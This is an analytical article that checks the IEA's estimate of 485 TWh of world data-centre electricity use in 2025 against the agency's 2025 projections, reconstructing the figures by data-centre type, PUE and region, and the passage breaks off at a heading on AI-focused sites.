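# Data-centre electricity use in 2025 compared with the IEA's 2025 projections

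## The two IEA reports and the figures to compare

A data centre houses the computers that run websites, cloud storage, business software and artificial intelligence (AI). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. A year before it published that estimate, the agency projected that their use would more than double between 2024 and 2030, with AI as the most important cause. The first full year that can be compared with that projection is 2025.

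The IEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and most of western Europe. It also has looser ties with other countries, including China and India. It studies supply and demand for oil, gas, coal, renewables and electricity, and uses this work to advise governments on keeping energy reliable, affordable and sustainable.

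Energy agencies have only recently become concerned with data centres, largely because data centres can be built faster than the transmission lines that supply them. A data centre can be running in two to three years. A new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). Planners of grids and power stations therefore have to commit money based on demand projections for several years ahead. New data centres have to wait for a connection if the projection is too low, and somebody has to pay for underused lines and power plants if it is too high.

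### Two reports, a year apart

*Energy and AI* came out on 10 April 2025, and news outlets reported its main finding the same day, for instance in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). In the foreword, Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, wrote that policy makers and markets had often lacked the tools to understand what AI would mean for energy, so the agency built a new global model of data-centre electricity demand. The agency wanted to know how much energy AI and its data centres need, how the energy sector can supply it, and how far AI can help that sector run better and innovate faster.

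On 16 April 2026 the agency published a follow-up, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The first of its eleven questions is whether recent market trends have led the IEA to adjust its outlook for data-centre demand. Over the previous year, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks had become common, waits for grid connections and electrical equipment had lengthened, and the public had begun to worry about electricity prices. AI companies had also disclosed more about the energy individual tasks use.

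Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh led both reports, and their teams used the same modelling approach, which starts from server shipments. The IEA is therefore assessing its own projections when Spencer and colleagues write that growth in 2025 was "in line with IEA projections". The 2025 total is also a model estimate, not a sum of meter readings. These points don't make the finding wrong, but they are reasons to look at evidence from elsewhere. The IEA published a more recent outlook than the April 2026 report on 19 November 2026, the annual *World Energy Outlook*, which includes *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026).

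### What a data centre contains

Servers, the computers that process and store data, use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre. Separate storage systems use about 5%, and the switches and routers that move data around the building use up to another 5%. Cooling takes much of the rest, with a share that ranges from about 7% at efficient sites run by the largest technology companies to over 30% at less efficient ones. Lighting and offices use a little. Data centres also need batteries and backup generators to prevent interruptions, though these rarely run.

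The IEA sorts these facilities into three types. Hyperscale data centres are the very large sites of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Colocation and service-provider data centres rent out space, with or without computing equipment, and each can have thousands of customers. Enterprise data centres belong to businesses and institutions that run them for their own use. In the 2025 report, the three types had 37%, 36% and 28% of world capacity (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

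Enterprise sites still had 85% of data-centre capacity in 2005. Over the following decade, the move from them to larger, better-run facilities helped hold growth in electricity use to about 3% a year while internet traffic multiplied. Growth averaged 10% a year between 2015 and 2024, as the number of servers rose faster and some of the older efficiency gains slowed.

Conventional servers use only ordinary processors (CPUs), while accelerated servers also have chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Developers rely on accelerated servers to train and run AI models. Spencer and colleagues use "AI-focused data centre" to mean one with large numbers of these servers. The IEA had already used that term in its 2025 report, but the report's press release, *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*,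 uses "AI-optimised" instead.

The label describes the equipment, though, not what it is used for. Some AI runs on conventional servers, and some non-AI scientific computing runs on accelerated ones. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres therefore only approximates the electricity use of AI.

The totals also exclude telecommunication networks, which used around 280 TWh in 2023, and computers, phones and other connected devices, which used around 440 TWh. Together, these used about 720 TWh, about twice the 360 TWh that the IEA gives for data centres that year. The IEA also counts cryptocurrency mining separately.

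### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

News stories about data-centre electricity use often confuse gigawatts with terawatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and measures power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours and measures energy, the amount of electricity the equipment uses over a period, here a year. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year.

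The IEA equates 1,200 kilowatt-hours with roughly a tenth of a US household's annual electricity use, which implies that a household uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At that rate, one terawatt-hour would supply about 83,000 US households for a year, and the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 would supply about 40 million.

Companies usually announce new data centres in gigawatts of capacity, but data centres use much less electricity than they would at full power. In the annex to the 2026 report, Spencer and colleagues put the world's installed data-centre capacity in 2025 at 114 GW, including cooling and other supporting equipment. Running at full power all year, that equipment would use about 1,000 TWh (114 GW × 8,760 hours). They estimate that it actually used 485 TWh, which is an average draw of about 55 GW (485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours). The average draw was 48% of installed capacity,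 a ratio that engineers call the capacity factor.

### Projections with conditions attached

The IEA's outlook consists of four "cases", each projecting how much electricity data centres would use if a stated set of assumptions held. The agency uses several cases because nobody knows how fast people will take up AI, how much more efficient chips and models will become, or how soon utilities will clear the bottlenecks in power supply.

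The Base Case, the central projection, is based on current regulation and the computer industry's own expectations for server shipments over the next few years, and it continues that trend afterwards. In the Lift-Off Case, AI spreads faster, manufacturers keep up with demand, and developers have more freedom over where they build and how they power their sites. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI and other digital services as the Base Case, but better software, hardware and buildings meet it with less electricity. In the Headwinds Case, AI spreads more slowly, companies that struggle to earn money from it cut their investment, and local constraints delay construction.

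The four cases of April 2025 ranged from around 670 TWh to over 1,260 TWh for 2030, with a central figure of 945 TWh. The IEA also extends all four to 2035 but treats the 2035 figures as exploratory, since industry forecasts for chips and servers reach only three to five years ahead. Spencer and colleagues updated the same four cases in 2026.

Because the projections are conditional, a miss can come from either the assumptions or the model. If electricity use in some year is well above the Base Case, the industry may have shipped more servers than it expected, which would make an assumption wrong, or the servers may have drawn more power than the model estimated, which would be an error in the model. Even when a projection matches actual use, it may contain errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

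### The headline figures

Five numbers, all for the world as a whole, frame the comparison.

| Quantity | Figure | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in 2024 | about 415 TWh | April 2025 |
| Base Case projection for 2030 | about 945 TWh | April 2025 |
| Electricity use in 2025 | 485 TWh, up 17% | April 2026 |
| Rise in 2025 at AI-focused data centres | 50% | April 2026 |
| Base Case projection for 2030 | about 950 TWh | April 2026 |

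The annex to the 2026 report still gives 945 TWh for 2030, which the main text rounds to 950. The annex also gives 416 TWh for 2024, which agrees with the earlier estimate.

A rise of 17% is fast even for this sector, where electricity use had grown by around 12% a year since 2017, according to the IEA. Total world electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the agency's press release on the second report, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

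### The sector in proportion

Data-centre electricity use is growing fast from a small base, so its share of world demand remains small. Spencer and colleagues put that share at slightly more than 1.5% in 2025 and around 3% in 2030. World totals that the IEA published elsewhere in 2026 allow a rough check. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives them as 28,200 TWh for 2025 and 33,600 TWh for 2030. The agency later raised the 2025 total to 28,600 TWh, according to Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. Dividing data-centre use by these totals gives about 1.7% for 2025, using either total, and 2.8% for 2030, which is close enough to the agency's rounded shares.

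Data centres' share of the world's electricity use rose slowly, from 1% in 2005 to 1.5% in 2024. In the IEA's Base Case, the share roughly doubles by 2030. Data centres would then be using slightly more electricity than all of Japan did when the IEA made the projection.

In the IEA's Base Case, data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the projected growth in world electricity demand to 2030. Industry, electric vehicles, household appliances and air conditioning each add more. The totals in Down To Earth give a similar share. Data centres add 460 TWh of the 5,400 TWh increase between 2025 and 2030, which works out to 8.5%. In the decade to 2024, they accounted for only around 4% of world demand growth, and space cooling added almost three times as much.

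Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can be the main concern for grid operators in places such as Virginia or Texas because they are more geographically concentrated than, for example, electric vehicles. In 2024 they used more than 4% of all electricity in the United States, slightly less than 2% in Europe and 1.1% in China. Nearly half of US data-centre capacity was in five regional clusters. The IEA expected data centres to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030.

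The IEA says that data-centre electricity use in 2025 matched its projection. But its headline projection was for 2030, so testing this requires a path from 2024 to 2030 and a value on that path for 2025. Even if the total matches, the figures for individual regions or types of data centre may not.

A match in 2025 is limited evidence about 2030, because all four cases start from the same estimate for 2024 and are hard to tell apart after only one year. Annual growth also has to increase in absolute terms for data centres to reach 945 TWh in 2030. They added about 70 TWh in 2025 and would have to add an average of 92 TWh in each of the next five years, as calculated from the agency's figures.

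## How the IEA calculates data-centre electricity use

Very few governments require data centres to report their electricity use, and most operators do not publish it separately. The IEA therefore estimates how many servers are running and how much power each one draws on average, then adds the electricity used by storage, network equipment, cooling and the building's other needs.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed this "bottom-up" method over the past two decades. The IEA applies it to the whole world and describes it in an annex to each of its two reports. The IEA also uses many of the laboratory's technical assumptions, chiefly those in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

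### From shipments to servers in use

The main input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. The basic series, produced in 2024 by the market-research company International Data Corporation (IDC), covers 2019 to 2028, so its figures for 2025 onwards were forecasts. Spencer and colleagues check the series against data from Omdia and SemiAnalysis, two firms that follow the technology and chip industries, and from the Borderstep Institute, a German research institute. They also draw on academic studies and on older market reports from the consultancy Gartner.

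Nobody has an exact count of shipments, even for past years. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 update of the Berkeley model, describes how market analysts estimate AI chip shipments. They combine reports from server makers with data on chip factories and memory production, and they also estimate revenue from chip sales and convert it to units using average prices. Chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves are particularly hard to count, because the manufacturers report their revenue from custom chips as a single sum. One of the main reasons Smith and colleagues lowered their estimates of past US electricity use was that the reported number of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 had been revised down.

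Most of the servers running in any year were shipped in earlier years, so the IEA also needs to know how long they stay in use. According to Smith and colleagues, 5.9 million servers shipped in the US in 2024, but the total number installed was 30.9 million. The IEA takes server lifetimes from Shehabi and colleagues, who assumed an average of 4.4 years up to 2019, rising to 5.7 years by 2023. They used the same lifetimes for accelerated servers because they had no separate data.

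Server lifetimes have a large effect on the results. In the Base Case of its 2025 report, the IEA projected that the world's stock of servers would grow by more than 60% by 2030, with about a third of that growth coming from servers staying in use longer.

The IEA calculates installed capacity by multiplying the stock of equipment already in place by the power of each unit. Operators usually fill new buildings gradually, so a data centre may have room and power for far more servers than it holds. The capacities that developers announce therefore tend to be larger than those in the IEA's model.

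### Average power per server

A server rarely runs at full power all year. For each type of data centre, the IEA estimates average power with this formula:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Idle power is what a server draws when it is switched on but doing no useful work. Maximum power is the most a working server draws in practice, which differs from the manufacturer's rated power, especially for accelerated servers. Utilisation is the share of the server's computing capacity in use, averaged over time. In the formula, power rises linearly from idle power at zero utilisation to maximum power at 100%.

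For example, an accelerated server with a maximum power of 10 kilowatts (kW), an idle power of 2 kW and a utilisation of 60% would draw an average of (10 − 2) × 0.6 + 2 = 6.8 kW. The three inputs are round numbers, not the IEA's, though the agency does expect the rated power of servers with eight accelerators to pass 10 kW. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the server would use about 60 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 60,000 kilowatt-hours. If the data centre had a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.13, meaning that the whole site used 1.13 times as much electricity as its computing equipment, the total would be about 67 MWh, roughly what five or six US households use in a year.

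The result depends heavily on utilisation. The same server would average 5.2 kW at 40% utilisation and 3.6 kW at 20%. Idle power matters more when utilisation is low. Raising it from 2 kW to 3 kW increases the server's electricity use by 6% at 60% utilisation and by 22% at 20%.

The IEA takes its utilisation rates from Shehabi and colleagues' US estimates. Its 2025 report gave averages below 20% for small enterprise data centres and up to 50% for hyperscale ones. The agency bases the idle power of conventional servers on trends in a database of standardised efficiency tests. Idle power fell from around 60% of rated power in 2010 to around 35% in modern servers. For accelerated servers, the agency has to use estimates from published research.

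### Storage, networks and cooling

The IEA derives the stock of storage drives from hard-disk shipment figures published in 2021, and uses US estimates for the split between hard disks and solid-state drives. It assumes that drives have the same characteristics in every type of data centre and that their utilisation stays constant.

The IEA estimates the electricity use of network equipment from the number of ports that servers need, and assumes that switches and routers run at 100% utilisation. But it estimates the number of fast links between AI servers from the stock of accelerated servers alone. These methods are rough, but storage and networks each use only about 5% of a data centre's electricity, so an error of a fifth in the storage figure would change the total by about 1%.

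IT use is the electricity used by servers, storage and networks together. The IEA multiplies it by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to include cooling, lighting and losses in power equipment. PUE depends on the type of data centre, because large operators run more efficient buildings, and on climate, because hot places need more cooling. The IEA starts with published PUE estimates for each combination of type and climate, then adjusts them over time based on improvements that companies report.

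Finally, the IEA adds up the electricity use of the three types of data centre. The annex to the 2026 report contains enough data to repeat this for 2025.

| Type of data centre | IT use (TWh) | PUE | IT use × PUE (TWh, calculated) | Total in the annex (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 177 | 1.13 | 200.0 | 200 |
| Colocation and service provider | 114 | 1.49 | 169.9 | 170 |
| Enterprise | 61 | 1.89 | 115.3 | 115 |
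| All three | 352 | 1.38 | 485.8 | 485 |

Enterprise data centres use about a third as much electricity for computing as hyperscale ones, but more than half as much in total, because their PUE is higher. Across all types, data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025. Computing used about 352 TWh of this, and cooling and other building equipment used the remaining 133 TWh, or 27%.

### Dividing the world among regions

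The IEA estimates global computing capacity, then divides it among regions before applying PUE. It bases this division mainly on IDC's breakdown of the server market by region. For more detail, it uses data-centre revenues, databases of construction projects and a World Bank index, published in 2016, of how widely each country had adopted digital technology.

Regional figures are therefore less certain than the world total. If the IEA assigns a server to the wrong country, the world total still includes it and changes only because the two countries have different PUEs. In 2025 the average PUE was 1.30 in the United States and 1.47 in China, so moving 10 TWh of IT use from one to the other would change the world total by only 1.7 TWh.

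### Rebuilding the 485 TWh

Multiplying the annex's figures for IT electricity use and average PUE gives a world total for 2025 of 352 TWh × 1.38 = 485.8 TWh. The IEA gives 485 TWh. The difference comes from rounding the average PUE, which is closer to 1.378.

The other calculation multiplies the installed capacity of 114 GW by the 8,760 hours in a year and the capacity factor of 48%, which gives 479 TWh, about 6 TWh too low.

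Rounding explains this gap too. A published capacity factor of 48% could be anything from 47.5% to 48.5%, and a capacity of 114 GW anything from 113.5 to 114.5 GW, so the total could be from about 472 to 486 TWh. For example, a capacity of 114.4 GW and a capacity factor of 48.4% would give 485 TWh.

The calculations confirm that the IEA's tables are consistent with one another. They are not evidence that data centres used 485 TWh, because IT use, PUE, capacity and the capacity factor all come from the same model.

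### Changes between the two reports

The 2025 and 2026 reports describe the method in almost the same words. Both cite the same IDC series from 2024 as the central input and the same US estimates for lifetimes, power and utilisation. The 2026 report adds newer Omdia data for shipments of AI accelerators, as well as project databases from Omdia and the energy research firm BloombergNEF to help divide capacity among regions.

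In the 2026 report, the term "capacity factor" replaces "load factor" from the 2025 report, but the calculation is the same. The new term is clearer because in the electricity industry "load factor" usually means average demand as a share of peak demand.

The estimates for earlier years hardly changed. The estimate of world use in 2023 fell from 361 to 360 TWh, and the 2024 estimate stayed at 416 TWh. Estimates for some small regions changed proportionally more. The 2024 estimate for Central and South America fell from 1.7 to 1.4 TWh, perhaps because of the new project data. The 2024 values for PUE and for the capacity factor are identical in the two reports for all three types of data centre, which suggests that the IEA did not change its assumptions about how servers run.

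Berkeley Lab has since changed some of those assumptions. Smith and colleagues published their update two months after the IEA's second report, too late for the agency to use it. They now assume that accelerated servers last five years. They also halved the assumed utilisation of servers that run finished AI models for users, from 40% to about 20%. Operators have to install enough of these servers for the busiest hours, so many are lightly used for the rest of the day. For the illustrative server above, the lower utilisation would cut average power by 31%.

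### What agreement with the projection can test

Spencer and colleagues label the 2025 total as an estimate in their chart. When they wrote, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had not yet published their electricity use for 2025. The 485 TWh estimate and the projection come from the same kind of model, with largely the same inputs, so comparing them tests the projection much less than comparing it with measured use would.

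The comparison still tests the forecasts of 2025 server shipments that the IEA had to rely on in April of that year. If export controls, a chip shortage or a fall in investment had held shipments well below those forecasts, newer data would have brought the estimate for 2025 below the projection. The match between the two is some evidence that the hardware arrived roughly as the industry expected.

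This evidence is limited because the IDC series behind the 2026 report still dates from 2024, and Spencer and colleagues do not explain how much the newer Omdia data changed the report's figures for 2025. Most servers that ran in 2025 were also installed before the year began. Data centres worldwide used 416 TWh in 2024, so new shipments could mainly affect the 69 TWh of growth in 2025.

Comparing the 2025 estimate with the projection would not reveal errors in utilisation, idle power or server lifetimes. If accelerated servers spend less time working than the IEA assumes, for example, both figures would be too high by a similar proportion and would still agree. The same would happen if operators retired old servers sooner than the IEA assumes, or if newly shipped servers stood unused while they waited for a power connection. The IEA mentions no adjustment for such delays in its description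 of the model.

These errors could noticeably affect the IEA's estimate of total use. In its 2025 report, the IEA attributed 15% of data-centre electricity use in 2024 to accelerated servers. If those servers used a fifth less than it estimated, its world total for that year would be about 12 TWh too high, even before counting the electricity saved on cooling. That is almost a fifth of the growth in 2025.

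Smith and colleagues tested how much such assumptions affect their main projection for US data-centre electricity use in 2030, which is 649 TWh. Cutting shipments of AI accelerators by 15% lowered this figure by 11%. Shortening the life of accelerated servers from five years to four lowered it by 9%. Raising both the idle power and the utilisation of servers that run AI models for users from 20% to 30% had the largest effect of the three, increasing it by 21%. The effects would be smaller for the world in 2025, when AI servers made up a smaller share of data-centre use than the 55% that Smith and colleagues expect in the US by 2030.

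Little measured data is available to settle the question. Smith and colleagues base their 20% figure for idle power on measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory, another US government laboratory. A hardware designer at a major chip company confirmed the figure, but other industry experts told them it could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. For utilisation, they had to rely almost entirely on what experts told them.

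Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, but their projection for the United States in 2030 is about 50% higher than the IEA's 426 TWh. They attribute the difference to different assumptions about shipments.

Estimates from different methods vary widely. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review for an intergovernmental programme on energy-efficient equipment, found estimates of world use in 2020 ranging from less than 200 TWh to 1,200 TWh. The IEA's figure is 269 TWh. The agency argues that careful comparison of several data sources leads to estimates close to its own, and cites work by George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă, who wrote the review. Their support is useful but not fully independent, because Kamiya contributed to the analysis and drafting of the IEA's 2025 report and Coroamă was one of its peer reviewers. Checking estimates against electricity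 use that companies and national statistics offices have measured can reveal errors that a comparison of similar models would miss.

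## Total use in 2025 against the projection, by type of data centre and by region

In April 2025 the IEA gave no numerical projection for 2025 to compare with the later estimate. Its annex tables cover 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2030. One chart plots all four cases for years including 2025, but its web page, the IEA's *Global data centre electricity consumption by sensitivity case, 2020-2035* (2025), offers no data to download. Spencer and colleagues did not give the projected figure a year later either.

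*Tracking data center capacity growth* (2025), a short item published on 15 July on the engineering news site Electronics360, cited IEA statistics for 2025 of about 485 TWh of electricity use and 114 GW of installed capacity, up 17.7%. A chart on Voronoi, a data graphics site, gave IEA-based figures of 485.4 TWh and 114.3 GW and labelled 2025 as projected. Both outlets may have used the Energy and AI Observatory, a set of online data tools that the IEA launched after its April report, though neither names it.

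### The same figure nine months apart

The annex to the April 2026 report has the same two numbers for 2025, 485 TWh and 114 GW. The IEA's statement is literally correct, because the estimate equals the projection to the nearest terawatt-hour.

Two separate calculations would rarely agree that closely. In July 2025 manufacturers had yet to ship about half of the year's servers. If shipments had been 5% above or below the forecast, the year's growth of 69 TWh would have changed by roughly 3 TWh or more, enough to show in the rounded total. The rest of the Base Case also hardly changed. The 2024 figures for electricity use by hyperscale, colocation and enterprise data centres are the same in both annexes, and so are the 2030 figures.

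The simplest explanation is that the IEA reused the value for 2025 from its 2025 Base Case as the new estimate. Its analysts may instead have checked the value against newer shipment data and found no reason to change it. Spencer and colleagues do not say which. If the IEA reused the value, the estimate and the projection agree because they are the same number, and their agreement is not evidence of how many servers the industry shipped in 2025.

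### The constant-growth path

Neither outlet gave 2025 figures for individual regions or types of data centre. To test those, one has to draw a path from 2024 to 2030. The constant-growth path joins the two years at one steady percentage rate, and for the world as a whole the calculation is:

- 945 ÷ 416 = 2.272, the growth factor over six years
- the sixth root of 2.272 = 1.147, or growth of 14.7% a year
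- 416 TWh × 1.147 = 477 TWh in 2025

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a web chapter of the 2025 report, puts the same growth rate at "around 15% per year". The estimate for 2025 is 8 TWh, or 1.7%, above what 15% growth would give.

That gap is probably not a forecasting error. If the July 2025 figure was the Base Case value, the Base Case was 8 TWh above its constant-growth path in 2025 because it projected slightly faster growth at the start of the period. If use instead rose by the same amount every year, it would grow by 88 TWh a year and reach 504 TWh in 2025, 19 TWh above the estimate. Constant percentage growth fits the recent record better, since the IEA's figures show use rising by 56 TWh in 2024 and 69 TWh in 2025.

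Calculated at constant growth rates, the other three cases the IEA published in April 2025 would have reached 450 TWh (Headwinds), 463 TWh (High Efficiency) and 501 TWh (Lift-Off) in 2025. The estimate of 485 TWh is closest to the Base Case, about a third of the way from it to the Lift-Off Case. The four cases span only 51 TWh, and uncertainty about how heavily servers are used could account for a good part of that range.

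Spencer and colleagues give the same estimate of the 2025 total twice, with different rounding. In the executive summary, they write that use grew by 17% to 485 TWh. In the first chapter, they write that it grew by "more than 15%", adding around 70 TWh, to "almost 500 TWh". Both descriptions fit an increase from 416 to 485 TWh, which is 69 TWh, or 16.6%. The rounded 500 TWh figure should not be used for further calculations, because an increase from 416 to 500 TWh would be 20%.

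### More computing and less overhead

The IEA estimates that data centres used more electricity in 2025 because the electricity use of their IT equipment rose by 19%, from 295 to 352 TWh. Average PUE, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its IT equipment, fell from 1.41 to 1.38, so cooling and other overheads used less electricity relative to computing.

If PUE had stayed at its 2024 level, the additional 57 TWh of IT use would have raised the total by 80 TWh (57 × 1.41). The lower PUE saved about 11 TWh, so the total rose by 69 TWh. Applying the PUE change first gives 79 and 10 TWh, so the order makes little difference. Overhead still grew, from 121 to 133 TWh, but at about half the rate of IT use.

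PUE fell because buildings of each type became more efficient and because computing continued to move away from enterprise sites, which have the highest overhead. The average fell from 1.14 to 1.13 at hyperscale sites, from 1.53 to 1.49 at colocation sites and from 1.92 to 1.89 at enterprise sites. If each type's share of IT use is held at its 2024 level, better buildings account for roughly three-quarters of the fall and the move away from enterprise sites for one-quarter. This split is approximate because the published PUE values have only two decimal places. Part of the improvement in buildings is also an assumption of the model.

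The extra computing came from additional equipment, much of it for AI, rather than heavier use of existing equipment. Installed IT capacity rose 21%, from 68 to 82 GW, while IT electricity use grew slightly less. The overall capacity factor, which is a model estimate, fell from 49% to 48%.

If IT electricity use and PUE had each followed a constant-growth path, IT use would have reached 343 TWh and PUE 1.39. Higher IT use raised the total by about 12 TWh relative to its own constant-growth path, and lower overhead reduced it by about 4 TWh, leaving a net gap of 8 TWh.

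### Hyperscale sites above their path, enterprise sites below

The same calculation for each type of data centre gives the following, in TWh.

| Type of data centre | 2024 | 2025 on the constant-growth path (calculated) | 2025 estimate | Difference (calculated) | Growth in 2025 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 166 | 190 | 200 | +10 | 20% |
| Colocation and service provider | 144 | 167 | 170 | +3 | 18% |
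| Enterprise | 106 | 119 | 115 | −4 | 8% |
| All three | 416 | 477 | 485 | +8 | 17% |

The differences add up to 9 instead of 8 because of rounding. Hyperscale sites added 34 TWh, about half of the year's growth. Colocation sites added 26 TWh and enterprise sites 9 TWh.

Electricity use for computing grew by 21% at both colocation and hyperscale sites. Total use grew more slowly at colocation sites because their PUE fell by more. Hyperscale operators had little overhead left to cut because, with a PUE of 1.13, cooling and other non-computing uses took only about 12% of their electricity.

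One year's split between the types is weak evidence of a trend. In 2024 colocation sites added 32 of the 56 TWh of growth, a 29% rise in their use, while hyperscale sites added 18 TWh. Hyperscale sites added more than colocation sites in 2025, but the order could reverse again.

The shortfall at enterprise sites is due more to the assumption of constant growth than to anything that happened in 2025. Enterprise use grew by an average of 5.7% a year between 2020 and 2024, as calculated from the IEA's tables, but the Base Case has it doubling by 2030, which requires 12.3% a year. The IEA expected businesses to move out of their own data centres only slowly, so its projection has enterprise sites sharing in the general expansion. A constant-growth path assumes that the faster rate begins at once. Growth of 8% in 2025 was above the earlier average, and it is equally consistent with a gradual acceleration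 and with a projection that is too high.

### The United States above its path, China and Europe below

The two reports give almost the same regional figures for 2030, which are needed to calculate the regional paths. Both give 426 TWh for the United States and 277 TWh for China. Europe's figure rose from 113 to 114 TWh, which could be rounding. The largest proportional change is in Central and South America, where the figure fell from 3.3 to 2.7 TWh, too little to affect the comparison. All figures in the table are in TWh.

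| Region | 2024 | 2025 on the constant-growth path (calculated) | 2025 estimate | Difference (calculated) | 2030, first and second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 211 | 224 | +13 | 426 and 426 |
| China | 102 | 120 | 117 | −3 | 277 and 277 |
| Europe | 68 | 74 | 72 | −2 | 113 and 114 |
| Asia Pacific outside China (calculated) | 48 | 54 | 56 | +2 | 101 and 101 |
| Everywhere else (calculated) | 15 | 17 | 16 | −1 | 29 and 27 |
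| World | 416 | 477 | 485 | +8 | 946 and 945 |

The regional paths do not add up exactly to the world path, because the regions have different growth rates and the figures are rounded, but the pattern is still clear. Use in the United States was 13 TWh, or 6%, above its path, which is more than the worldwide difference of 8 TWh. Use in China, Europe and most smaller markets was slightly below their paths, while use in the rest of Asia Pacific was slightly above.

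US data centres used 41 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of 22%, and accounted for 59% of the worldwide growth in use. Use grew by 15% in China and 6% in Europe. Installed capacity rose by 17 GW worldwide, including 10 GW in the US, where it went from 42 to 52 GW.

In April 2025 the IEA expected China and the United States together to account for nearly 80% of growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030. Their combined share in 2025 was close to that, at 81%, but the United States accounted for more of the growth, and China for less, than projected for the whole period. In the Base Case, the United States accounts for 46% of the world's growth over the six years to 2030 and China for 33%. In 2025 the United States accounted for 59% and China for 22%.

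Part of this difference, as with enterprise sites, comes from the path's constant growth rate. China's data-centre use grew by 13% a year between 2020 and 2024, compared with 18% a year on the path. Europe's grew by 4.5% a year, compared with almost 9% on the path. If the IEA expected growth in these regions to pick up gradually, both could have been below the path in 2025 without missing the projection. This explanation fits Europe, where growth rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, better than China, where it fell from 21% to 15%. For the United States, growth on the path is only slightly faster than before, at 15% a year compared with 14%, so a rise of 22% is more notable.

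The shortfalls in China and Europe are only 3 and 2 TWh respectively, which may be too small to need explaining. Spencer and colleagues mention developments consistent with slower growth in both regions, though they do not connect them with the 2025 figures. Senior Chinese officials, including the president, warned against investing too much in data centres, and developers there cancelled many projects. In the European Union, data-centre capacity had grown more slowly than the world average for a decade.

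### How far to trust the regional split

The US difference is the largest, but it depends on how the IEA divides the world's computing capacity among regions. At the average US PUE of 1.30, the 13 TWh difference corresponds to 10 TWh of IT use, or 6% of the US total of 173 TWh. If the IEA had wrongly assigned that much computing to the United States, actual US data-centre use would have matched the projection.

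An error of this size is plausible, especially for China, because the IEA warned in its 2025 report that large gaps in the data make Chinese use hard to estimate. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, also found that world use grew by 17% in 2025, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*, but the think tank put the United States at 256 TWh and China at only 74.4 TWh. Its figure for China is more than a third below the IEA's, and its US figure is 14% above. The two countries' combined total is 330 TWh in its estimate and 341 TWh in the IEA's, so the two organisations disagree mostly about where the electricity was used.

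Without the IEA's 2025 projections for each region, nobody can tell whether US use exceeded what the agency expected. The Base Case may have projected 224 TWh for the United States in 2025, just as it apparently projected 485 TWh for the world. The calculation does show that US use differed from a steady path by more than the small difference for the world as a whole.

### The share of growth in US electricity demand

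In April 2025 the IEA expected data centres to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030. They accounted for around half of the growth in 2025, according to *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, a chapter of the IEA's Global Energy Review 2026. Total US demand grew by 2% that year.

The two IEA publications are consistent on this point. If the 41 TWh rise at data centres was half of the growth in US electricity demand, total demand grew by about 82 TWh. If that was a 2% increase, demand in 2024 was around 4,100 TWh. Data centres' 183 TWh would then have been 4.5% of US electricity use that year, which agrees with the IEA's figure of "more than 4%".

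Data centres' share of US electricity demand growth roughly doubled, from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025. In 2024, US demand grew by 2.8%, or roughly 110 TWh on the same basis, and data centres' use rose by 29 TWh. Their share increased in 2025 because they added more than in 2024, while the rest of the economy added only about 41 TWh, down from more than 80 TWh.

Weather strongly affects this share. The winter of 2025 was cold in the United States, with nearly 10% more heating degree days (a measure of how much heating buildings need), so electric heating added to demand. In a milder winter, total demand would have grown less, and data centres would have made up more than half of the growth. A hot summer or a recovery in manufacturing could lower the share again without any change at data centres. The IEA's expectation covers the whole period to 2030, over which such swings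 should partly even out. A single year near one half is therefore consistent with that expectation but does little to confirm it.

The share also depends on the uncertain US estimate. If US data centres had followed their constant-growth path, they would have added 28 TWh, or about 40% of the growth in US demand with everything else unchanged.

Data centres accounted for a much smaller share of growth in electricity demand in every other large market than in the United States. World demand rose by around 800 TWh in 2025, the IEA reports in the same chapter. Data centres contributed 70 TWh, or about 9%, close to the share of just under 10% that the agency projects for the period to 2030. In China, demand grew by 5.1%, or about 460 TWh, to more than 9,500 TWh. Data centres contributed 15 TWh of that increase, or around 3%.

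## The 50% rise at AI-focused data centres and the growth projected to 2030

The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, about three times as fast as at data centres as a whole. The agency has published much less about these sites than about the whole sector. The annex to its 2026 report has no row for them, so readers have to work backwards from growth rates and a single figure for 2030 to estimate their electricity use in 2024 or 2025.

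### "More than quadruple" and "triple"

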